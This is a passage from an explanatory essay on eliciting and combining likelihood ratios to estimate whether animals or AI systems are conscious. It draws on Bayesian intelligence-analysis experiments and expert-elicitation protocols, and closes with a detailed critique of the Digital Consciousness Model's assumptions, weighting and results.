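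| What people gave | Who combined the evidence | Final odds of war when the ratio group's were 99 to 1 | Change in odds for each tenfold change in the ratio group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios | Computer | 99 to 1 | 10-fold |
| Posterior odds | Each person | 4.0 to 1 | 2.6-fold |
| Posterior probability | Each person | 4.6 to 1 | 2.4-fold |
| Insurance price | Each person | 1.9 to 1 | 1.9-fold |

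The groups agreed closely about which way the evidence pointed, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between the ratio group and the others. But the ratio group went much further on the same evidence. Edwards concluded that PIP was more than twice as efficient as its nearest rival. (He also called it close to 400 percent more efficient than the insurance group, but the line he fitted gives about 270 percent.)

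"Efficient" here means only that the odds moved further. The invented crises had no right answers, so a group that exaggerated every ratio would have looked just as efficient. The ratio group also leaned more towards peace than the other groups did, and Edwards admits that he can't tell which group was biased.

A smaller experiment in the same report used pairs of letters as evidence, for which the experimenters could work out the true ratios. Multiplying the ratios people judged gave results roughly as extreme as the correct ones, sometimes more and sometimes less, and far better than the posterior odds people judged directly. Earlier studies that Edwards reviews had less consistent results. In a simulated bombing campaign, posteriors calculated from people's judgements were better than posteriors they stated directly, but in a more complicated version the calculated posteriors were slightly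 worse.

The size of the judged ratios also depended on training. In the main test, each person in the ratio group gave about 105 judgements stronger than 2 to 1, out of 5,400. In the other groups, people changed their minds by that much only 10 to 16 times. The trainers had told the ratio group that a ratio as big as 2 was rare. That was reasonable because they had written the reports to be weak, but nobody can tell a judge how strong a typical indicator of consciousness is.

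In a follow-up experiment, six people watched the posterior change as they entered their ratios, and five did not. For every tenfold change in the second group's final odds, the first group's changed only about 4.4-fold. Edwards thinks that people who could see the posterior were partly choosing ratios to produce the one they wanted. The groups were tiny, but the precaution is easy to take, so someone judging ratios for consciousness shouldn't watch the probability of consciousness change as she works.

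### What intelligence analysts found

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes how the CIA tested the method on real crises. Analysts judged only likelihood ratios, and a machine calculated the odds from them. Zlotnick liked that analysts who had already called war unlikely didn't have to defend that opinion each time a report came in. They only had to judge how well each hypothesis predicted the report. This could help with consciousness too, since many of the experts have defended a theory in print.

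But the analysts ran into several problems. Evidence about a government's current policy goes out of date, so somebody has to keep reducing the old ratios. A finding about a chatbot can also go out of date if the developer replaces the model behind the name. Whether people believe a report also depends on how much they already believe the hypothesis. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to send missiles to Cuba tended to doubt the refugees who said they had seen them. Someone who is sure that crabs feel nothing may likewise be quick to doubt a report that crabs guard their injuries.

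The catch-all hypothesis also made ratios hard to judge. Suppose a large country threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The threats have already ruled out a peaceful version of "no invasion", leaving the version in which the large country only wants to frighten its neighbour. A country that is bluffing moves troops too, so the ratio is close to 1, even though the troops look like strong evidence of an invasion in hindsight. Zlotnick says that experienced analysts remember this pattern ruefully. A ratio judged early in an assessment may therefore need changing later, if other evidence changes the most plausible version of not-C.

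Some evidence may have influenced the event instead of resulting from it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, presumably hoping to make this less likely. Someone applying Bayes' rule mechanically would raise the odds of missiles, because Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if missiles were on their way. For such cases, analysts imagined that the odds had been even before the evidence appeared, and said what the odds would be after it. Since even odds equal 1, their answer was the likelihood ratio.

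Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a more regular use of the method in the mid-1970s, for possible wars in Vietnam, on the Sino-Soviet border and in the Middle East. In each round, analysts from different offices sent in evidence they thought relevant. A coordinator tidied the wording and sent everyone the full list without saying who had contributed what. Each analyst then judged every item alone, giving a probability for each hypothesis.

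In one example, an Israeli finance minister said on the radio that the country's economy was one of war and scarcity. An analyst might give that statement a probability of 0.99 if Israel was planning to attack Syria and 0.8 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, which would raise the probability of a planned attack from 0.10 to 0.12.

Schweitzer found it fairly easy to get analysts to give numbers, even though they were used to words. He also noticed a slight tendency for analysts to manipulate the results when they disliked where their own assessment was heading, so the main charts didn't identify individuals. Readers liked the reports, though he admits this may have had more to do with the brief, clear charts than with the validity of the estimates.

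Neither author could say whether the method predicted wars better than ordinary analysis, even though everyone in the field learns within 30 days whether the attack came. The surprises that matter are rare, and one event can't show that an estimate of 10 percent was wrong. Zlotnick adds that Bayes' rule protects analysts from bad reasoning when they add up the evidence, but not when they judge the individual items, which is where much of the difficulty lies.

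### Choosing the question

Unlike Edwards, Shiller and colleagues preferred a model built on two conditional probabilities, partly because the mathematics is simpler and easier to explain. They had considered asking for the false positive rate, which is how often non-conscious systems have a feature, and a "diagnostic odds ratio" describing how the feature is related to consciousness. They think users will find it more intuitive to judge how probable a feature is if consciousness is present than to think about these two quantities at the same time.

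A diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a feature among conscious systems divided by its odds among non-conscious ones, whereas a likelihood ratio divides the probabilities. Suppose a judge thinks that an animal would tend its wounds with probability 0.8 if conscious and 0.4 if not. The odds are 4 and 2/3, so the odds ratio is 6, but the likelihood ratio is only 2. This difference is a good reason not to ask judges for an odds ratio, but it doesn't count against asking for a likelihood ratio.

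The disagreement with Edwards mostly disappears because each side was asking about a different kind of evidence. "Does the animal tend its wounds?" is a yes-or-no question about a general property, with no irrelevant details. A transcript of one conversation with a chatbot is more like the report about the cake, which does contain such details. It therefore seems better to ask for both probabilities when the evidence is an indicator, and for the ratio when it is a particular observation. The Israeli example shows what happens when people give probabilities for a particular observation. Taken literally, 0.99 is absurd, because no war plan makes it nearly certain that a minister will say those words on the radio. The analyst would have to mean that a remark of that general kind was to be expected.

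Asking for both probabilities, where it can be done, has other advantages. It lets other people see and dispute the false positive rate. It also shows how strongly the indicator's absence would count as evidence, which can't be worked out from the ratio alone. For example, a ratio of 2 could come from probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, in which case the ratio for absence is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. It could also come from 0.02 and 0.01, in which case the ratio for absence is 0.99 and absence is almost no evidence either way.

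### Grades in words

Shiller and colleagues used verbal grades to specify how strongly the Digital Consciousness Model's 206 indicators, 20 features and 13 stances bear on one another. "Support" describes how much more often conscious systems have a feature than non-conscious ones, and "demandingness" describes how rarely non-conscious systems have it. The same grades link indicators to features. Each scale has nine steps. The positive steps are weak, moderate, strong and overwhelming, which correspond to 1.5, 3, 8 and 50. The negative steps mirror them, and the neutral step has the value 1.

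Grades are quick, and they don't imply that anyone can tell a ratio of 2.9 from one of 3.1. But a judge can easily mistake which likelihood ratio her word will produce. Suppose her numbers are the 0.8 and 0.4 from before. The false positive rate of 0.4 is exactly what "weakly demanding" means in this model, and the likelihood ratio is 2. The paper defines support as the likelihood ratio, so she should choose either "weak" or "moderate". But the model's formula gives a ratio of 1.25 for "weak" and 1.67 for "moderate". To get close to 2, she has to choose "strong", which gives 2.1.

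This is because the formula multiplies the odds of the feature by the support value. Support therefore works as an odds ratio, which the model's designers didn't want users to think about, and her odds ratio is 6. The formula also increases support for features that non-conscious systems rarely have. "Weak" support from an overwhelmingly demanding feature produces a likelihood ratio of 9.8, while "overwhelming" support from a neutral one produces a likelihood ratio of 2. The second figure at least makes sense, because a neutral feature has a false positive rate of one half, so its likelihood ratio can't go above 2. Shiller and colleagues do publish a table of the likelihood ratios for some combinations. Anyone who uses grades should probably show the judge the two probabilities her words imply and ask whether she accepts them.

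### Working back from a posterior

The CIA's trick for Kennedy's warnings suits much of the evidence about consciousness. On many theories, an animal's brain structure helps to produce its experience, if it has any. It is therefore natural to ask, "If you had thought it was fifty-fifty whether the animal is conscious, what would you think after learning about the structure?" Someone who answers "two in three" has given a likelihood ratio of 2. Asking how probable the structure is "if the animal is conscious" is odd, because it treats the structure as a symptom of experience.

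One can check her answer by asking again with a different starting probability. If she had started at 0.2, a ratio of 2 should take her to about 0.33. If she says 0.5, she has implied a ratio of 4 and needs to think again.

The drawback is that she has to judge how likely consciousness is, which asking for ratios was meant to avoid. Zlotnick concedes that the trick follows the mathematics of Bayes but not its spirit. A firm sceptic may be unable to imagine being at fifty-fifty. In Edwards's test, people who judged posteriors revised their probabilities much less than those who judged ratios, so a ratio worked back from a posterior may well be too close to 1. The trick is best kept for evidence that makes the ordinary questions sound strange.

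### A procedure for a group

Part of Schweitzer's routine came from Delphi, a method that the RAND Corporation developed in the late 1940s. In Delphi, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Two widely used modern protocols keep this basic procedure. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") comes from researchers in Australia who needed expert estimates for conservation and biosecurity. The two differ in some details, but either would apply to wound-tending roughly as follows.

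A coordinator first specifies which animal the item concerns, what counts as tending a wound, and which non-conscious animals the judges should have in mind. Everyone gets the same summary of the evidence and can ask what it means. Training also happens at this stage. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a brief lesson in representing and combining information. Afterwards their probabilities were more consistent with one another and with Bayes' rule. Such training removes one source of error, but the study doesn't show that it improves judgments of how often a non-conscious crab tends its wounds.

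Each judge then writes down her two probabilities and her reasons in private, so that a confident first speaker can't pull the others towards his number. The written reasons help the group find differences that have nothing to do with the animal. Suppose one judge puts the false positive rate at 0.1 and another at 0.4. When the coordinator shows the group its answers, they may see that the first judge was thinking of careful, prolonged wound care and the second of any rubbing at all. The group can fix the definition, and both judges revise in private. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about the crabs themselves.

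In IDEA, the coordinator finally pools the answers with a formula, often a simple average. In SHELF, the group discusses and agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everyone. An average is easier to reproduce, but the result depends on which quantity is averaged. Suppose two judges both put P(E given C) at 0.8, but one puts P(E given not C) at 0.1 and the other at 0.4, so their ratios are 8 and 2. The plain average of the ratios is 5. Averaging their logarithms gives 4, and averaging the probabilities first gives 0.8/0.25, or 3.2.

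Averaging the ratios directly is a mistake. If one judge gives 2 and another gives 1/2, their judgments are equally strong in opposite directions, yet the average is 1.25, which favours consciousness. Edwards averaged the logarithms instead, which gives a combined ratio of 1. Averaging the probabilities makes more sense if the group is unsure only about whose false positive rate is right, because a false positive rate is already an average over possibilities.

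### Scoring the judges

Roger Cooke's "classical model", which researchers have used for nuclear safety and volcanic hazards among other things, weights experts by how well they do on test questions. These come from the same field as the real questions, and the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each question an expert gives a central estimate and a range. The method scores whether the true answers fall above and below her estimates, and inside her ranges, about as often as they should, and how narrow the ranges are. High scorers get more weight, and experts below a cut-off get none.

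Every step of SHELF or IDEA works for questions about consciousness, even though the answers aren't known. Cooke's scoring needs known answers, so organisers could set test questions about related facts instead, such as how many crustacean species in a set of published experiments rubbed an injury, or how many times in 1,000 fresh conversations a given chatbot will say it feels sad.

Questions like these would catch people who are careless with numbers or who don't know the animals. It's less clear that they should determine how much weight each person's estimates get. A biologist might predict crab behaviour very well and still have no special insight into what a crab without conscious experience would do.

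Experts aren't especially good at judging frequencies, even when they can check them. Forensic handwriting examiners face much the same task as a judge of consciousness. To say how strongly a shared feature links two documents, an examiner has to know how common the feature is among other writers. Kristy Martire, Bethany Growns and Danielle Navarro asked examiners and novices to estimate how common various features are in American handwriting, and compared their answers with survey data. The examiners did only modestly better than the novices, and their errors were large enough that the researchers questioned whether courts should rely on such estimates. Combining several examiners' estimates in a suitable way improved accuracy substantially.

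Those examiners had spent years looking at handwriting, and they were estimating something that anyone can count. People who estimate a false positive rate for consciousness have neither advantage, so they are unlikely to do better. Schweitzer describes analysts who identified military units from photographs. They began with educated guesses about how often each type of unit would have, say, a group of ten tanks. A study of known units later supplemented those guesses, but no such study can be done for consciousness.

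### Whom to ask

Edwards thought that a judge of likelihood ratios should be an expert on the source of the data and on the hypotheses, and should know enough about likelihood ratios to understand what it means to estimate one. Few people meet all three conditions when the hypotheses are about consciousness. For example, a biologist who studies crabs and a philosopher who defends a higher-order theory may each know little about the other's subject.

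In the Digital Consciousness Model, Shiller and colleagues mostly set the likelihood ratios themselves, after reading the literature and consulting specialists. They asked 16 people who knew language models how probable it was that each indicator was present in those systems, and six of them answered every question. Two people did the same for chickens, and the team filled in the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Another 13 experts on consciousness rated how plausible each stance was.

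This is a sensible way to finish a first version, and the team describes expert data as a significant bottleneck. But it means that the fewest people judge the numbers that are hardest to judge. Rethink Priorities, the organisation that built the model, argued in an early design document that such a model is useful partly because it gives critics something specific to criticise. That applies particularly to the ratios, which other groups could judge again from scratch.

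The split between facts and theories isn't clean either. One survey question is whether a system shows consistent patterns in its choices, "systematically preferring or avoiding" certain activities. The answer for a language model depends partly on what the respondent thinks a preference is. Shiller and colleagues worry that people sympathetic to machine consciousness will answer such questions more generously. They suggest recruiting people with varied views and checking whether their answers correlate with their opinions about machine consciousness.

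For the likelihood ratios themselves, it seems best to put both kinds of expert in the same group but ask them different questions. The theorist says what her theory requires and which systems would count as non-conscious. The person who knows the animal or the program says how often those non-conscious systems would show the indicator, and by what mechanism. Each can then object to the other's answer.

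Organisers could also put the questions to a language model, which can answer many of them without fatigue. They could score it on test questions with known answers, as they would a person. But if its answers match the experts', it may only be repeating what they have written. It would be most useful for suggesting rival explanations that the human judges had missed.

### Four numbers for an invented animal

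Suppose a judge initially gives an animal a 0.20 probability of being conscious. Researchers have reported four findings about it. The animal, the findings and all the numbers are invented, and they replace the earlier figures for crabs.

| Finding | P(E given C) | P(E given not-C) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends its wounds | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Trades shock against shelter | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
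| Tends a wound less under anaesthetic | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Fails to learn across a time gap | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

She expects most conscious animals of this kind to tend their wounds, but she thinks many non-conscious ones would too, through a simple grooming reflex. In the trade-off finding, the animal puts up with a stronger shock to stay in a good shelter than in a poor one. That takes more than a reflex, so she gives it a lower false positive rate. She thinks the anaesthetic finding is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a drug that blocks signals from the wound would reduce a reflex as well as pain.

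The last finding is that the animal failed to learn a connection, so she starts from the probabilities of success. In the training task, a light goes on and off, and a shock follows after a pause. Learning to connect the two is called trace conditioning, and it is one of the indicators in the Digital Consciousness Model. She thinks a conscious animal would learn the connection with probability 0.6 and a non-conscious one with probability 0.2. The probabilities of failure are therefore 0.4 and 0.8, so failure halves the odds that the animal is conscious.

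She has judged each finding as if it were the only one. The first and third overlap, since an animal that never tends its wounds can't tend them less under anaesthetic.

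## Combining many judged ratios into one result

If the four findings about the invented animal are independent, the judge can multiply her ratios to get 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 6. Her prior of 0.20 is odds of 1 to 4, so her posterior odds are 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, or a probability of 0.60 that the animal is conscious.

But two of the findings overlap, so she can't count both in full. For any two findings,

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid C)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not-}C)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid C)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not-}C)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, C)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{not-}C)}$$

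The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of the second finding for someone who already knows the first. Multiplying the separate ratios is correct only if this fraction equals the ratio she gave the second finding on its own.

By the judge's own estimates, the anaesthetic finding adds nothing once she knows that the animal tends its wounds. She thought that 0.8 of conscious animals tend their wounds and that 0.7 of conscious animals tend them less under anaesthetic. Every animal in the second group is also in the first, so among conscious animals that tend their wounds, 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 do so less under anaesthetic. For non-conscious animals the figure is 0.35/0.4, which is also 0.875. The anaesthetic finding therefore has a ratio of 1, the product of the ratios is 3, and her posterior is 0.43, so she again thinks that the animal probably isn't conscious.

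The overlap could have been partial. If she had thought that a grooming reflex often survives the drug and had given the anaesthetic finding a false positive rate of 0.20 instead of 0.35, the finding would have added a ratio of 0.875/0.5 = 1.75. Shiller and colleagues illustrate partial overlap with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The second copy adds no evidence, whereas a different paper that relied on the same wire report would add some, though less than one with its own reporter.

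Dependence can also make evidence stronger. The judge gave wound-tending a probability of 0.8 in conscious animals and 0.4 in non-conscious ones, and gave trading off shock against shelter 0.6 and 0.2. If the two behaviours are independent within each group, 48% of conscious animals and 8% of non-conscious ones do both, so the combined ratio is 6. But perhaps the non-conscious animals that tend wounds are simple creatures with good reflexes, and the ones that make trade-offs are mostly different, more flexible animals. If only 2% of non-conscious animals do both, and the conscious figure is still 48%, the ratio is 24. Alternatively, every non-conscious animal that makes trade-offs might also tend its wounds, so that 20% do both, while as few as 40% of conscious animals do. The ratio is then 2. The separate ratios are 2 and 3, but the combined ratio could be anything from 2 upwards.

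### Three remedies for overlap

The most accurate remedy is to judge each finding given the ones before it. The judge asks how often a non-conscious animal *that already tends its wounds* would also make the trade-off, and how often a conscious one would. The order shouldn't affect the combined result, so she can check her answers by judging the findings in a different order. If she starts with the anaesthetic finding, its ratio is 2, and wound-tending then has a ratio of 1 because it is certain whether or not the animal is conscious.

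This gets difficult as the list grows. The tenth question is about a non-conscious animal that has already shown nine signs of consciousness, and hardly anyone can clearly picture one. But it is probably a good mimic and would quite likely show the tenth sign too. Similarly, once the language model in the earlier example has said it feels sad, models trained on human talk of feelings make up 97% of the non-conscious possibilities (0.540/0.556), and those models would readily say they feel lonely too.

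For longer lists, one can group related indicators under a shared node, an intermediate property that they are all signs of. Suppose the node is "responds to its injuries", and that 0.8 of conscious animals and 0.4 of non-conscious ones have this property. Rubbing, limping and guarding are all signs of it. Each appears in 60% of animals that respond to their injuries and 20% of those that don't. One sign by itself has a ratio for consciousness of 0.52/0.36, or 1.44. (All of these numbers are invented.)

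| Signs found | Ratio if multiplied directly | Ratio through the node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 40 | 2.00 |

Ten signs make it practically certain that the animal responds to its injuries. But that property has a likelihood ratio of only 2 for consciousness, so no number of signs can raise the combined ratio above 2. This limit is correct if the signs are evidence of consciousness only because they show that the animal responds to its injuries. If guarding a limb is evidence of consciousness for some further reason, the calculation leaves that evidence out.

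Grouping signs doesn't remove double counting within the group. Suppose a node starts at even odds, two nearly identical signs each favour it 3 to 1, and a third counts 3 to 1 against it. The odds should stay even, but a judge who treats the signs as independent gets 3 to 1 in favour.

A cruder method is to discount each ratio by multiplying its logarithm by some fraction. Halving the logarithms of the wound-tending and anaesthetic ratios reduces their product from 4 to 2, which happens to be correct here. If she halved all four logarithms, the combined ratio would fall from 6 to about 2.4 and her posterior to 0.38, because she would be weakening the trade-off finding for no reason. Discounting is quick and at least makes some allowance for the problem, but somebody has to choose the fraction, and no fraction below 1 can be right for findings that strengthen each other.

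### How the Digital Consciousness Model is built

The Digital Consciousness Model uses grouping on a large scale. Its bottom level has 206 indicators, such as whether the system is made of carbon-based molecules or how well it solves unfamiliar visual puzzles. The indicators are evidence for about 70 subfeatures, which are evidence for 20 features such as intelligence, agency and biological similarity. (Some indicators connect directly to a feature.) The features are evidence for consciousness.

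Shiller and colleagues use linguistic ability as an example to explain the middle layers. If they had 20 tests of grammar and only two of meaning, the grammar tests would far outweigh the others, although grammar is a small part of linguistic ability. With one subfeature for grammar and another for meaning, the number of tests of each matters much less.

Each of the 13 stances has its own version of the top layer. On the higher-order stance, which ties consciousness to a system's representation of its own mental states, self-modelling is by far the most important feature. On the embodied agency stance, the important features are having a body, being an organism and pursuing goals. The lower links are the same on every stance, so a good puzzle score is equally strong evidence of intelligence however a stance relates intelligence to consciousness.

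Experts judged which indicators language models (16 people) and chickens (two) have, and 13 others rated the stances. The team supplied everything else, including the prior and the strength of every link. (It also filled in obvious indicators itself, such as whether a system is carbon-based.)

The experts answered in probabilities, but in the model each indicator must be either present or absent. The team therefore averaged the experts' probabilities for each indicator and used the average as the chance that the indicator is present in a random draw. If the average is 0.8, the indicator is present in about 80% of the draws. The team drew hundreds of complete sets of indicators and estimated the probability of consciousness on each stance for each set. When the experts had no view about an indicator, the team left it out, which is how one should treat an indicator that doesn't apply.

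### From "strong" to a ratio

Each link has a grade for support and a grade for demandingness. The recipe treats demandingness as the odds that a non-conscious system *lacks* the feature, and "strong" has the value 8 on both scales. On the embodied agency stance, for example, having a body is both strongly supportive and strongly demanding. The recipe turns those two grades into probabilities as follows:

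1. It starts with the pair of numbers (3, 3 × 8), or (3, 24), for non-conscious systems. The first number stands for having the feature and the second for lacking it, so P(F given not-C) = 3/27 = 0.11.
2. Because the feature is strongly demanding, it triples the support from 8 to 24. (It would multiply by 8 for an overwhelmingly demanding feature, by 1.5 for a moderately demanding one, and by 1 for the rest.)
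3. It multiplies the first number of the pair by this amplified support and leaves the second alone. The pair for conscious systems is (72, 24), so P(F given C) = 72/96 = 0.75.

If the feature is present, the ratio is 0.75/0.11, or about 6.7. If it is absent, the ratio is 0.25/0.89, or about 0.3. Finally, the recipe adds some uncertainty to both probabilities without changing their averages. Data from many systems could shift them, but the team ran the model on one system at a time, so the probabilities hardly change.

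The amplification in step 2 is hard to justify. According to Shiller and colleagues, it reflects an intuition that supportive evidence should count for more when a feature is highly diagnostic. But a low false positive rate already raises the ratio. Without amplification, strong support gives a ratio of 1.8 for a feature of neutral demandingness and 4.5 for a strongly demanding one. Tripling the support raises the 4.5 to 6.7, so the recipe counts the feature's rarity twice.

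### Overlap inside the model

At every level, the model assumes that the items under a node are independent given the node's state. The team calls this assumption unrealistic but hopes that the shared subfeatures partly prevent double counting, as in the wound example.

Many of the indicators are closely related. The list includes both "Self-Representation" and "Self-Representations", which ask almost the same question. Four others ("Relationships", "Long-term Relationships", "Preferential Social Interactions" and "Stable Social Interactions") all concern whether the system treats particular individuals consistently. An expert who says yes to one of these will probably say yes to the rest.

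The only node above the features is consciousness itself, so nothing limits double counting among them. The embodied agency stance, for example, relies on three features, all graded strongly supportive and strongly demanding. (Two of them, being an organism and pursuing goals, aren't on the paper's list of 20 features, so they may be subfeatures.) If a system clearly has all three, the combined ratio is 6.75 × 6.75 × 6.75, or about 308, which would raise a prior of 1/6 to 0.98.

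That calculation assumes that only one non-conscious system in 729 has all three features. But almost any animal has a body, is an organism and pursues goals, whether or not it is conscious. If the three features always occur together, and the combination is as rare as each feature was assumed to be, the ratio is only 6.75 and the posterior is 0.57. Chickens score 0.82 on this stance, so at least some of their score seems to come from counting nearly the same fact more than once.

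Assuming independence also misrepresents theories on which two features are *jointly necessary*, meaning that a system lacking either one can't be conscious. With two features graded like the ones above, a system that has one and lacks the other gets a ratio of 6.75 × 0.28, or 1.9. The model would treat this as mild evidence for consciousness, even though the theory rules consciousness out. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that some theories work like this and say that future versions could build in correlations. They left correlations out because the model would be slower to run, and because specifying how correlated features relate to consciousness is much harder than grading them one at a time.

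The random draws involve a different independence assumption. Suppose the experts give one indicator a probability of 0.8 and another 0.9. The model draws them separately, so both are present in 72% of the draws and both are absent in 2%. If in reality every system with the first indicator also has the second, both should be present in 80% of the draws and both absent in 10%. Separate draws therefore produce too many mixed cases and too few extreme ones, which makes the results too moderate. Double counting has roughly the opposite effect, but there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

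### The results

The team gave every system the same prior of 1/6. It doesn't claim that this is the right prior for any of them, and chose it partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. Weighting the stances by the experts' ratings gives these results:

| System | Posterior | Published overall ratio | Ratio implied by the posterior | Range across stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
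| Humans | 0.85 | 28.33 | 28.3 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 at most |

Each implied ratio is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds of 1/5. For ELIZA this is (0.006/0.994) × 5, or about 0.03, so the evidence is about 33 to 1 against consciousness, not the 20 to 1 implied by the published 0.05. The published figure may come from rounding the posterior up to 0.01 before calculating the ratio. The latest version of the paper, which cites an article from August 2026, still has 0.05. The figure for chickens is also slightly off, which suggests that someone used a posterior of 0.48. Neither error changes the order of the systems.

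For language models, the 206 indicators give a combined ratio of 0.43, which cuts the odds of consciousness by a little more than half, about as much as the invented animal's single failure to learn across a time gap. This is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many indicators, mainly because the stances disagree. The evidence raised the probability of consciousness on four stances and lowered it on the other nine. The posterior was 0.57 on the cognitive complexity stance, which implies a ratio of 6.6 in favour of consciousness, and 0.02 on the biological analogy stance, which implies a ratio of about 0.1.

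Chickens score higher than language models on every stance except cognitive complexity and "person-like", which depends on whether interacting with the system feels like interacting with a person. Two of their lowest scores come from the higher-order and attention schema stances, which both emphasise a system's representation of its own mind. Humans score highest on every stance.

The 0.43 is an estimate for language models from 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The team deliberately left out later reasoning models, so the figure doesn't cover the systems people use now. *The Economist* has since used the team's model with newer data and a calibration step from a forthcoming version.

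### Weighting the theories

Getting one number from 13 stances requires deciding how much each stance counts. The experts rated each stance's plausibility from 0 to 10, and the team averaged the ratings and scaled the averages to add up to 1. Equal weights would be 7.7% each. The resulting weights run from about 3% for the view that consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields to just under 11% for the computational analogy stance, which looks for an overall resemblance to human information processing.

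The weights are this even because the experts disagreed so much. Three of them gave the biological analogy stance 9 out of 10 and two gave it 0, so the average is 5.5, though hardly any of them holds a view near that. Weighting the stances therefore made almost no difference. With equal weights, the posterior for chickens is 0.47 instead of 0.49, and the other three are unchanged at the precision given.

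Averaging the raw ratings also gives more influence to experts who use higher numbers. One expert's ratings add up to 80 and another's to 33, so the first has more than twice as much influence on the weights. Scaling each person's ratings to add up to 1 before averaging would fix this. It would still be unclear what a rating means, since someone who gives one theory 8 and another 4 may not think the first is twice as likely to be true.

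The weights also depend on how the team divides up the theories, so theories can be double-counted just as indicators can. Recurrent processing, the view that consciousness comes from feedback loops, appears as two stances, a general one and one restricted to perception. The experts rated neither above 4 on average, but together they get 13% of the weight, more than any other stance. If the team had split global workspace theory instead, that theory would have gained weight.

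One remedy is to group the theories as well. Chandaria and colleagues present their levels of description partly to explain why some clusters of stances in the Digital Consciousness Model tend to agree. Someone could first weight the levels, then divide each level's weight among its theories, so that adding another version of a theory wouldn't increase its level's total weight. They would still have to defend the level weights.

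A more basic objection is that such weights are guesses. One commenter on *digital consciousness model results and key takeaways*, a forum post about the project, complains that earlier work on animal welfare gave three models weights of 30, 10 and 60 percent with about one line of explanation. The commenter argues that people who can't justify their weights don't know how to weight the models at all. Equal weights give nearly the same published averages, so the objection matters most for readers with firm views about consciousness. A reader who is confident that consciousness is biological, for example, should use the 0.02 and mostly ignore the 0.08.

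The average also treats the 13 stances as the only possibilities. The list omits panpsychism, quantum theories and the view that consciousness is an illusion, among others, and the correct theory may be one that nobody has thought of. Shiller and colleagues considered reserving some weight for an unknown theory but decided against it, because they didn't know how much weight such a theory should get or what it would predict. They think that general stances such as biological analogy cover some of the gap. If a tenth of the weight were reserved for a theory on which none of the evidence matters, the posterior for humans would drop from 0.85 to 0.78, and the implied ratio from 28 to about 18. The posterior for language models would rise from 0.08 to about 0.09. Such a theory pulls every system's posterior back towards its prior, and the posteriors furthest from their priors change most.

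### Why the average has no single likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio shouldn't depend on the prior, but the overall ratios in the results table do, at least if they come from averaging posteriors over theories.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two theories. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100 under theory A and 1 under theory B. She updates separately under each theory, averages the two posteriors, and works out the ratio that would have produced that average.

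| Prior | Posterior on A | Posterior on B | Average | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 34 |
| 1/6 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 6.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.09 |

The evidence and the theories are the same in every row, but the implied ratio falls from 34 to about 2 as the prior rises. It approaches 50.5, the ordinary average of 100 and 1, at very low priors and 1.98 at very high ones. A probability can't go above 1, so when the prior is high, theory A can raise the average only slightly, however large its ratio is.

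Such a case has a true overall ratio, but it can't be calculated from the two ratios without the probabilities behind them. Suppose that on theory A, conscious systems show the evidence with probability 0.5 and non-conscious ones with probability 0.005, while on theory B both probabilities are 0.5. If the prior is the same on both theories, the overall probabilities are the averages, 0.5 and 0.2525, and the overall ratio is 1.98 whatever that prior is. If the probabilities are instead 1 and 0.01 on theory A, and 0.01 for both on theory B, the separate ratios are still 100 and 1, but the true overall ratio is 50.5.

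The two cases differ so much because the evidence also bears on which theory is true. In the first case, with a prior of 1/6, the evidence has a probability of about 0.09 on theory A and 0.5 on theory B, so someone who sees it should cut her credence in theory A from 50% to about 15%. The ratio of 100 then has little effect on her result, because it holds only on theory A. Averaging with fixed weights leaves out this update. In effect, it assumes that both theories made the evidence equally probable, which for given likelihoods can be true at one prior at most.

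Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that their averaging is non-Bayesian. Keeping the weights fixed is defensible for chatbots. A theory isn't meant to predict what engineers build, so if they build a chatbot with some feature that the theory's defenders consider rare, it would be strange to count that against the theory. Fixed weights are harder to defend for humans. Humans score only 0.60 under the general recurrent processing stance, and the team notes that a low score for a creature we know to be conscious may be a reason to doubt the stance, though it may only mean that the stance lacks good indicators.

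The likelihood ratio implied by the model's published results changes with the prior. For humans, a prior of 1/6 gives a posterior of 0.85, which implies a ratio of about 28, while a prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.95, which implies a ratio of 19. Rounding can't account for the gap, because the first ratio must be at least 27 and the second at most about 21. Averaging would make the ratio fall as the prior rises, but the published figures don't show how much of the fall it explains.

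The headline figures don't seem to be ordinary averages. Four stances put language models above 1/6, one of them at 0.57, and none puts them below 0.02. Even if the other three of those four were barely above 1/6 and the remaining nine stances were all at 0.02, the average would be 0.096 with equal weights and about 0.10 with the experts' weights. The paper reports 0.08 in both cases and calls it a median, so it is probably the middle value of all the runs pooled across the stances.

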